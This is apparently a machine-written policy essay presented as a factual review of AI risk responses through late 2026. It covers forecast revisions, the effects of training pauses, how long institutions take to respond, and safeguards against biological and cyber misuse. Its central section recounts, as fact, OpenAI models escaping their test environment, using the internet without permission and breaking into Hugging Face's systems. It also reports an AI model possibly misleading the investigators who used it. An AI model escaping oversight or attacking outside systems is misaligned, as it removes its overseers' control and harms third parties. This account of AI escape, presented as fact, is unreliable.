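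The November revision was more sudden. Lifland and colleagues say their biggest reason for it was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they estimate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was under 4 percent even in their most aggressive model. They were right to revise the model after a surprise of this size, but the new forecast depends heavily on one company and on evidence that the public can't see.

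The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies agree to slow down and the milestone doesn't arrive in 2027, the forecasters won't necessarily have been wrong.

### How AI 2027's predictions have fared

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred on most of the measures that Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade. It predicted that AI would score 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best model scored 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion compared with $18 billion.

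Lifland and Kokotajlo graded overall progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The story takes 32 months to get from April 2025 to superintelligence in December 2027. At 65 percent of that speed, it would take 49 months, until about the middle of 2029. They also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the end of takeoff to mid-2030.

Whether AI in 2026 was ahead of the scenario or behind it depends on the measure. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold speed-up in November put reality five months ahead. Naam calculates that the scenario's task lengths were more than 100 times those of real work at OpenAI and Google. Both could be right if AI speeds up research by doing a great many short tasks while people choose the direction and check the results. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities and judge which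 results to pursue. The company aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028.

The scenario also gave its leading company a three- to nine-month advantage over American rivals. Lifland and Kokotajlo now put the real lead at two months or less. With a shorter lead, a company that stops to investigate a warning would fall behind sooner, which may make its managers slower to decide.

### What a pause buys

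Delaying one stage of development does little to delay dangerous AI. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher.

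The delay is so small because research continues while the training run waits. Anthropic's researchers can still test ideas and improve their methods with the models they already have. The run should benefit from those improvements when it starts, which makes up for most of the lost time.

A waiting period would bar a company from using a new model for AI research until a set time after the model is finished, which would slow the process by which each model helps to build the next. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is longer than the wait because the rule applies to one new model after another. It is still only four months because researchers can go on using the previous model, which is only slightly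 worse.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15 percent cap on computing power for research on capabilities | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The cap comes from Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power to make AI more capable, and the cap would require it to cut that work by more than three-quarters. The rest of its computing power would go to customers and safety research. Even then, Larsen and Dean think a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to set up a more lasting arrangement.

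Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Of the measures in the table, only the cap would add at least one year. But all four estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they aren't independent. The group had also just been surprised by how fast AI was speeding up research.

A short pause could still be valuable if it shortened the left-hand side of the inequality. If Anthropic's engineers used the six weeks to build monitoring that would catch a problem in one week instead of three months, they would gain far more time than the 2 to 3 days by which the pause delays the danger.

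### How long institutions take

Institutions can act within days when someone already has the power to give the order. New laws and treaties usually take years, as these examples show:

| Type of response | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Company decision | OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, then rehired him | Less than a week |
| Emergency order | American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after its second fatal crash in 2019 | 3 days |
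| Emergency law | Congress approved a bank rescue after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008 | 18 days |
| Ordinary law | The European Union's AI Act, from proposal in 2021 to entry into force in 2024 | Over 3 years |
| Treaty | The Montreal Protocol, from the report of the ozone hole in 1985 to entry into force in 1989 | Over 3½ years |

Reaction times depend on which event counts as the first warning. The first 737 MAX crash killed 189 people, more than four months before the second killed 157. If the first crash was the first clear sign of danger, regulators took four and a half months to react. Companies can be slow too. About eleven weeks passed between Amodei's call for a slower pace and the announcement of Anthropic's training delay.

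In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). So the government can restrict AI without waiting for a long legislative process. But withdrawing a model from sale doesn't by itself stop the developer from using it internally, and in *AI 2027* the danger grows during internal use.

If governments had three months between the first sign and irreversible harm, they would have to rely on company decisions, emergency orders and perhaps an emergency law. With two years, they might pass an ordinary law. California passed SB 53 within nine months of its introduction, though its governor had vetoed a broader bill the year before. A treaty negotiated from scratch would probably take longer.

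Governments can negotiate even treaties quickly if they have prepared. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on a partial ban on nuclear tests in less than two weeks, after nearly five years of failed talks about a wider ban. By then they knew which issues they could not settle, such as inspections of underground tests, so they left those tests out. Governments might agree on an AI treaty as quickly if they had already worked out how to count chips and inspect data centres. If takeoff lasts only months, anyone who expects society to respond in time has to show that most of this preparation will happen before the first clear warning sign.

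### What would settle the disagreement

The right-hand side of the inequality will become clearer during 2027. If AI can't replace a company's human researchers by the end of that year, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the AI Futures Project's latest forecast will have been too early. Researchers could learn more before then by repeating METR's test with newer models. If METR's staff began to find AI-designed evaluations useful, the argument that AI lacks research judgment would be somewhat weaker.

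If pretraining loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year after OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and computing power, the acceleration is probably lasting and not just catch-up. Kaplan (2026) has published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which makes it easier to see whether the change is specific to OpenAI. He points out that loss leaves out the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Companies would therefore also need to publish how often AI completes real research tasks and how much this speeds up their research. This may get harder, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

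Companies and governments could measure how long they take to respond by running unannounced drills. A company could let an outside team plant evidence of sabotage in a test system, then record when its staff notice, when somebody with authority orders a shutdown and when the last copy of the system stops running. A government could time its response to a simulated warning from a company, including how long its lawyers take to establish who may order a shutdown. If the response took four months in these drills, it would come too late in a takeoff like the one in *AI 2027*, even if everyone took the warning seriously.

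## Whether AI incidents have led to action since 2023

Barnett predicted in November 2023 that people would take AI risk more seriously as AI became more powerful. In Hobbhahn's scenario, published eleven months earlier, one alarming incident follows another but the law hardly changes. There is now some evidence to compare both with, including a July 2026 case in which a leading company lost control of its own models.

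Whether AI incidents have led to action since 2023 depends on what counts as action. A company can end a voluntary pause at any time, and an open letter does not bind its signers. A law with fines is harder to escape, although legislators can weaken or repeal it.

### Rules made before any serious incident

Governments first acted on AI risk without waiting for an incident. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies training the largest models to report them to the government and share their safety test results. Two days later Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level.

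Much of this didn't last. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. The summits' name also changed, from "AI Safety Summit" in 2023 to "AI Action Summit" in Paris and "AI Impact Summit" in Delhi a year later.

The laws have lasted better. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Companies with the most powerful of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since passed laws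 on advanced AI.

These laws have at least changed what companies write down. In May 2026, OpenAI published a governance framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026).

In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that the organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited this decision. Anthropic's commitments and the Seoul promises shared a weakness, in that the companies that made them could withdraw them.

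### OpenAI loses control of its models

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was a loss of control in the looser sense that some writers use, because OpenAI lost oversight of the models for days but could stop them once it noticed.

The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

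| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees AI agents exchanging messages and using the internet, neither of which the company had allowed |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents cause an outage, makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that AI agents have attacked it, without knowing whose they are |
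| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full account, and two outside research groups publish theirs |

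Most of the reaction time was spent noticing the problem. About seven weeks passed between the first signs in May and the alert of 19 July, and public disclosure followed two days later. The leaders who handled the outage in early July didn't know what the other team had seen in May. They repaired the damaged system and restarted the tests, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

This is close to the evidence needed to support the low-competence explanation, because one part of OpenAI knew about the mistake and another part repeated it. OpenAI had also built monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't switched them on for these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may overstate how well the monitors work, because OpenAI improved them after studying this incident.

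Hugging Face responded better. Within about a week, it detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI, shut the attackers out, called in outside specialists and told the police. But when its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, they were blocked by safeguards that couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. They instead used a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the Trump administration had made companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. This earlier response to AI risk therefore made it harder for Hugging Face to respond to the attack.

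The damage was small. The models reached some of Hugging Face's internal data and credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with the public models it hosts. OpenAI and many others called the incident a "warning shot". Hobbhahn, who now runs Apollo Research, told Booth that it was an "important wake-up call" (*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026).

The outside investigators were two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and they published 91 pages. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. From 13 to 19 July the agents got further into OpenAI's own research systems, and the public has only OpenAI's short account of that week. The researchers also relied on one of the OpenAI models involved in the incident to read the records, and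 they wrote that they couldn't rule out that it had misled them, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

### What companies and governments did next

The table lists the main responses up to early December 2026. Some had other causes as well.

| Type | Date | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 28 July | AI company employees ask the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development |
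| Statement | 3 September | Sponsors of three state AI laws ask companies to agree on a slower pace |
| Statement | September | Anthropic's chief executive calls for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind back him |
| Voluntary step | 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks |
| Voluntary step | 20 September – 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models |
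| Voluntary step | 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved a model due for release in October |
| Voluntary step | 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord on AI safety |
| Voluntary step | October and November | Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside the companies |
| Voluntary step | 30 November | Anthropic announces that it has delayed its next training run by at least six weeks |
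| Binding rule | August | The European Commission gains the power to enforce the EU's duties for general-purpose models, on a date set in 2024 |

The only binding rule in the table was already in progress before the incident. Congress had passed no law in response by early December.

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had more than 1,200 signers a day after its release, including senior executives, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked for the means to slow AI down if necessary, but not for a slowdown yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the problem they were trying to solve, which is that a company that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors.

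In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a shared pace of development immediately and let outsiders verify it. They still wanted governments to act, but thought AI would probably move faster than governments could. Their doubts carry weight because they have had the most success in passing binding rules.

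### The cost to OpenAI

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI said it had responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. The new monitoring uses additional computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use to run.

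The episode also tested an earlier promise by OpenAI. In its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, the company committed to halt further development if a model reaches the "critical" level for cybersecurity, until it has specified good enough safeguards. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its upcoming Astra model might be at that level, and on 1 September it confirmed this in *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026).

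OpenAI partly kept the promise. It paused much of Astra's training and testing while it moved the work to more secure systems, but continued other Astra work that met the new requirements. The week it announced the pause, it also said it was rewriting the policy, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company is not really bound by rules it can rewrite just as they begin to restrict it, though there may be good reasons to update a policy written before anyone had seen models behave like this.

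A month later, OpenAI responded much faster to a smaller incident. A research model gained limited access to the internet on 20 September, and OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models the same day, according to the company's account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In the earlier case, OpenAI had taken about seven weeks to understand what it was seeing. Two incidents are too few to establish a trend, and both accounts come from the company, but the faster response is the clearest sign that an organisation learned from the first failure.

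OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters reported the decision, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the tests only delayed its product line.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Until this autumn, outside researchers mostly saw what a company chose to show them after the event. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November by giving access to four groups, including METR, but kept the right to redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. If evaluators with no stake in the tests had been working inside OpenAI in May, they might have asked why the agents were online.

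The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September goes further in one respect, because the US government is involved. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) The signers were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The accord is voluntary and had no dates at first. The companies agreed on them at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

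- **By 31 December 2026:** each company forms an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hires an outside auditor and announces a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** each company has minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to check that it is complying.

The accord sets no deadline for the auditors' work. A company could meet every deadline by hiring an auditor on December 31 who reports in 2028 or never reports at all. The accord could still matter if it makes later rules easier to write, since a law could require the audits that companies already accept.

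### How much the incident caused

Of the actions that followed the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's first pause and the outside investigation clearly resulted from it, although the company gave Astra's abilities as a second reason for the pause. The state legislators also cited recent attacks by AI agents.

The evidence that incidents led to action is weaker in other cases. Two members of Congress cited the Hugging Face incident as an example of the danger when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. But their draft was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face first commented publicly, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026). The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on a government order. Even if it had been law, OpenAI might not have had to report the incident, because the bill's reporting duty excludes events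 during structured testing.

"Pacing the Frontier" came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but it was mainly about AI that automates its own development, and its organisers may well have started work on it before July. Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's training delay. In August Anthropic had argued that its safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary. It changed its mind within the next three months, and rapid progress in AI is at least as likely a reason as the July incident.

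The results of November's midterm elections are even harder to attribute to AI incidents. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and candidates from both parties campaigned on AI. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, they talked mainly about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, not models that escape from tests. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by the AI policy outlet Transformer, concluded that AI decided few races, but that campaign groups favouring safety did well and the industry's did poorly. The results made strong legislation much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

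The incident also gave people arguments for fewer restrictions. An incident can persuade people that there is a danger without reducing their disagreement about what to do. Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to promote open AI tools for defenders. The alliance based its case partly on Hugging Face's trouble with the safeguards on commercial models. Hugging Face's chief executive called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

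### A fast and broad reaction

People who expect society to act in time can point out that all this followed an incident in which nobody died. The president and six of the largest AI companies signed an accord ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, which is less time than American regulators took to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its first fatal crash.

The reaction was also broad, coming from employees, chief executives, state legislators, members of Congress and the White House. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, saw even the quarrel over rival open letters as a hopeful sign that the world "is not sleepwalking into whatever future is coming."

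The record is also evidence against the theory that people get used to incidents. In April, Anthropic disclosed that a model had gained access it shouldn't have had, which the company discovered when the model emailed a researcher. If the public were growing numb, the July incident should have drawn a weaker response than the April disclosure, but it drew a much stronger one. The July incident was also much more serious, though, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter.

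### A late and lucky one

Sceptics can accept every item on the list and still think the response is weak. Booth reported that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the incident. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to report only incidents that risk a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it, such as one that kills more than 50 people. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the legislature passed a version that would have required disclosure, but that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

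The laws also have few provisions on models that a company uses only internally. The model mainly responsible in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's framework for meeting the Californian and European rules covers the models it has released, but internal ones only "in some cases".

Luck also played a part. The models attacked Hugging Face, a technology company that could detect them and was willing to say so publicly. Three days later, OpenAI's own alert picked up activity inside its systems, so OpenAI would probably have found that activity anyway. But without a public notice to compare it with, OpenAI might not have discovered the attack on Hugging Face so quickly. If the target had been a small hospital, it might have taken months to notice the intruder and might never have learned who it was.

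Many incidents may never become known outside the AI companies. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models under test reached real organisations. The public response to these incidents was much smaller, partly because the public knew much less about them.

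Some people also dismissed a failure that had been published and admitted. When Platformer's author posted about the escaped models on Bluesky, many people replied that the attack was a marketing stunt, or that a program with no intentions was nothing to worry about. Bluesky users are not a representative sample of the public.

People do seem to care about AI incidents, as the optimists argue, but the sceptics have the better case that no one can rely on the response. Nearly every response in the table depended on information that OpenAI or Hugging Face chose to disclose. If another company's models broke into a firm that never found out who did it, no American law would require the company to disclose the incident. If it kept quiet, there would be no investigation and no public pressure for a pause.

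### How the inattentive-humanity assumption has fared

The assumption that Barnett criticised contains several separate claims, and the record treats them differently. The scores are rough judgments.

| Claim | Record up to early December 2026 | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The public and politicians ignore AI risk | State laws, a White House accord and an election in which both parties talked about AI | No |
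| Companies carry on as usual after an incident | Two pauses and a shelved model at OpenAI, though no company stopped developing AI | Mostly no |
| Governments pass no laws against AI catastrophes | California, New York, Illinois and the EU have such laws, but the US federal government doesn't | Mostly no |
| The laws hardly touch the most dangerous work | No American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident or to secure its internal tests | So far, yes |

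A scenario in which nobody reacts to a visible AI incident would now be hard to defend as a prediction. Hobbhahn's scenario, in which the public forgets a deadly virus within a week, looks less plausible than it did in 2022. The record looks more like *AI 2027*, in which people react strongly but the companies keep racing. Axios noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and The Next Web reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that both were heading for stock market listings.

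Events have differed from *AI 2027* in one large way. In that story the leading company hides the danger until a whistleblower reveals it, but in 2026 OpenAI published an embarrassing account of its own failure. That October, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it also asked governments to "enact safety and security requirements" for companies like itself (OpenAI, 2026). A company risks little by making such a request before a legislature takes it up. Whether OpenAI supports or lobbies against a specific bill with a low reporting threshold will be a better test of its sincerity.

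### What 2027 would have to show

Barnett's own forecast of rules against deceptive AI runs to 2035, so one more year can't refute it. But several things could happen in 2027 that would show whether attention is turning into dependable action:

- **The accord's deadlines.** Hiring auditors on time would be a small success. It would mean much more if an auditor published an unwelcome finding and the company changed something because of it.
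- **A federal law.** The new Congress sits from January. A law would have to cover internal models, and its reporting duty would have to catch an incident like the one in July, in which nobody was hurt and the models were under test.
- **A costly decision that the company didn't choose.** So far the companies have decided when to pause and when to resume. A regulator, court or auditor would have to keep a model off the market, or a training run on hold, against the developer's wishes. The US government did the first to Anthropic in June 2026, but no general law sets out when it should do so again.
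- **Earlier detection.** The next time a model gets out, its developer should be the first to know, within hours, and should tell the victim. OpenAI's same-day pause in September is encouraging, but the model in that case hadn't attacked anyone.

The assumption that humanity is inattentive would become somewhat more plausible again if companies missed the deadlines without consequences, or if a second attack as large as July's led to a shorter pause and fewer demands for new rules. It would become most plausible if the new Congress held hearings all year but left the reporting threshold at 50 deaths.

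## Whether safeguards would stop misuse

Anyone who wants to cause a catastrophe with AI needs several things to go right, and different institutions can interfere with each. Someone planning an epidemic, for example, needs a model that will help, a company that will sell the materials, an unprotected population and a health service that reacts too late.

| Where people can intervene | Engineered epidemic | Cyberattack |
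|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer trains it to refuse, checks customers and watches for suspicious use | The same |
| The supplier | Companies that make synthetic DNA screen customers and orders | Cloud companies check who rents their computers |
| The target | Building owners clean the air, and governments stock vaccines | Software makers fix flaws, and operators install the fixes |
| The emergency services | Health agencies detect the outbreak and isolate the sick | Security teams disconnect affected machines and restore data |

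Suppliers matter more for preventing epidemics than for preventing cyberattacks. A design for a pathogen does no harm until somebody produces it, which is one reason the Georgetown research centre CSET recommends safeguards at several stages. A cyberattack doesn't require a laboratory, and an attacker who owns enough computers doesn't need a cloud company either.

Several imperfect barriers can together form a good one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the model's safeguards stop 80 percent of attempts, and the supplier, the target and the emergency services each stop half of those that reach them. Then 2.5 percent of attempts succeed, compared with 12.5 percent without the model's safeguards.

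When a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can refuse requests, ban customers and fix weaknesses found later. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its files, run it privately and train it to stop refusing. The developer can't recall the copies, so it can limit the model only before release.

### Forecasts of an epidemic

The most useful estimates of what safeguards could achieve come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Participants estimated the likelihood of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how various AI abilities and safeguards would change that risk.

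| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus, but both safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

One safeguard was a rule that the most advanced models must stay closed and be protected against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). The other was a legal requirement in the major economies that companies selling synthetic DNA and similar material screen customers and orders.

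The 0.4 percent estimate with safeguards should be compared with 1.25 percent. People often quote it with the 1.5 percent figure, but that figure belongs to a different condition. In the comparable case, AI raises the annual risk from 0.3 to 1.25 percent and safeguards lower it to 0.4 percent, removing about 89 percent of the added risk. Even if such an epidemic killed only 100,000 people, that reduction would save 850 lives a year on average.

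This result is much more encouraging than Bensinger's view of superintelligence, in which even a strong response barely lowers the risk. The study also gives officials conditional forecasts, which most scenarios don't.

But the forecasters' 0.4 percent estimate assumed that governments had adopted the safeguards, which they had not done by late 2026. It doesn't measure how likely governments are to adopt them. Companies were still publishing the weights of very capable models. American rules on DNA screening improve checks on federally funded research but don't bind every private supplier, according to Harvard's Belfer Center, so a buyer can look for a company with weak checks. The center also notes that health systems often identify an outbreak only after it has begun to spread.

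The baseline is the experts' overall forecast for 2028, which already allows for some progress in AI, so it isn't the risk in a world without AI. When the institute later ran a similar survey, it counted laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases, and stopping terrorists from using chatbots would not prevent accidents at legitimate laboratories.

Ten years without such an epidemic would hardly help to show which estimate is right. The chance of ten such years would be 86 percent if the true risk were 1.5 percent a year, and 97 percent if it were 0.3 percent.

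A related paper, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, puts the yearly risk at 0.15 percent, rising to 1.0 percent with stronger AI and falling well below that with safeguards. The similar pattern is only weak corroboration, because the Forecasting Research Institute helped with a survey for that paper too.

### Passing a test and working in a laboratory

The median forecaster expected AI to match the top team on the virology test after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the study would then put the yearly risk at 1.5 percent. That figure depends on whether a model that answers troubleshooting questions well can also help a beginner in the lab.

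A trial by the nonprofit Active Site suggests that in mid-2025 AI mostly couldn't help novices with laboratory tasks related to making a virus. The group gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt such tasks. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models, several of them with their biological safeguards removed. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

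The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 experts and forecasters to predict the results. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median guess was 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. Virologists overestimated the most, and generalists with good forecasting records came closest. After respondents saw the results, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

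They were right to change their minds only a little. The success rates correspond to four people with AI and five without, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. In a study by Scale Labs and its partners, non-experts with AI did better than trained experts on several sets of complex biosecurity tasks, though they did these tasks on a computer. The models' refusals seemed to make little difference. The two studies are consistent if laboratory skill is still a serious obstacle and refusals are a weak one.

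That would make suppliers especially important, because they can intervene no matter what the buyer has learned from AI. Estimates based on test scores would also exaggerate the present danger, but the gap could close as models get better at guiding practical work. Respondents expected 7 percent of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030.

Forecasts also varied widely around the median. In the first round of the follow-up survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005 percent or less and a quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least a 200-fold difference. The gap narrowed after respondents saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

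### What 272 experts expected from modest measures

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about particular safeguards. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* covers many more dangers but describes the response to them only vaguely. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The first of three rounds began in September 2025. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round.

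For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percent probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage. They did this once assuming that nobody would add AI-specific measures and again assuming that governments and organisations would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

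| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" is the category closest to misuse. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from the same abilities whether the cause is misuse, misalignment or an accident.

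With no new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic measures, five were still above 10 percent: the three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. No risk fell below 5 percent.

In the Delphi study, the measures removed a little over two-fifths of the risk from weapons and cyberattacks. In the epidemic study, the safeguards cut the total risk by about two-thirds, from 1.25 to 0.4 percent. The experts may not disagree much, because the two studies asked about different risks and safeguards. The Delphi category includes attacks by governments, which can build their own models and weapons, and cyberattacks that cost $100 billion without killing anyone. The Delphi measures were also a vague promise of cost-effective efforts, which is weaker than the two specific legal requirements in the epidemic study.

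The Delphi results are poor evidence that any particular safeguard works, because the experts didn't rate safeguards. On the five-point scale, average severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for every risk, although the risks were as different as cyberattacks and unemployment. The experts may have lowered their ratings on the general assumption that somebody would act, instead of working out what could be done about each danger. According to the study, risks with higher starting scores also had more room to fall.

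The experts' percentages may be too high. Some experts nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks they knew about, which may be the ones that worried them most. In past research, specialists often gave extreme events much higher odds than the best generalist forecasters did. The finding that specialists expect modest measures to leave a lot of risk is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

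### Taking attack material out of an open model

In computer security, the evidence goes beyond forecasts because people have already tested some safeguards. The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and planned to publish the weights within days. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. K3 was well behind the leading American models, but its safeguards didn't block requests for help with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

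Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October. This is one of the few safeguards that still works after people download a model, because it limits the model's knowledge instead of only training it to refuse requests. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model scored 81 percent on a hacking test, down from 90.5 percent before the removal.

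The previous model had scored 33 percent. Moonshot's precaution therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement, and the safer version was still far better at hacking than the previous model. The precaution probably had so little effect because finding a way into a program takes much the same skill as writing or repairing one. Somebody with enough computing power could also try to restore the missing knowledge through further training.

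Removing material might work better in biology than in computing if dangerous biological knowledge is more specialised. In computing, removal also hinders defenders, who may need an open-weight model when commercial safeguards block them, as Hugging Face's staff did in July.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

If attackers will have capable models anyway, the outcome depends largely on the target. Buterin argues for defence on the assumption that software makers can use the same AI to find flaws in their software before attackers do. They can now do this, but attackers can still exploit a flaw until someone repairs it.

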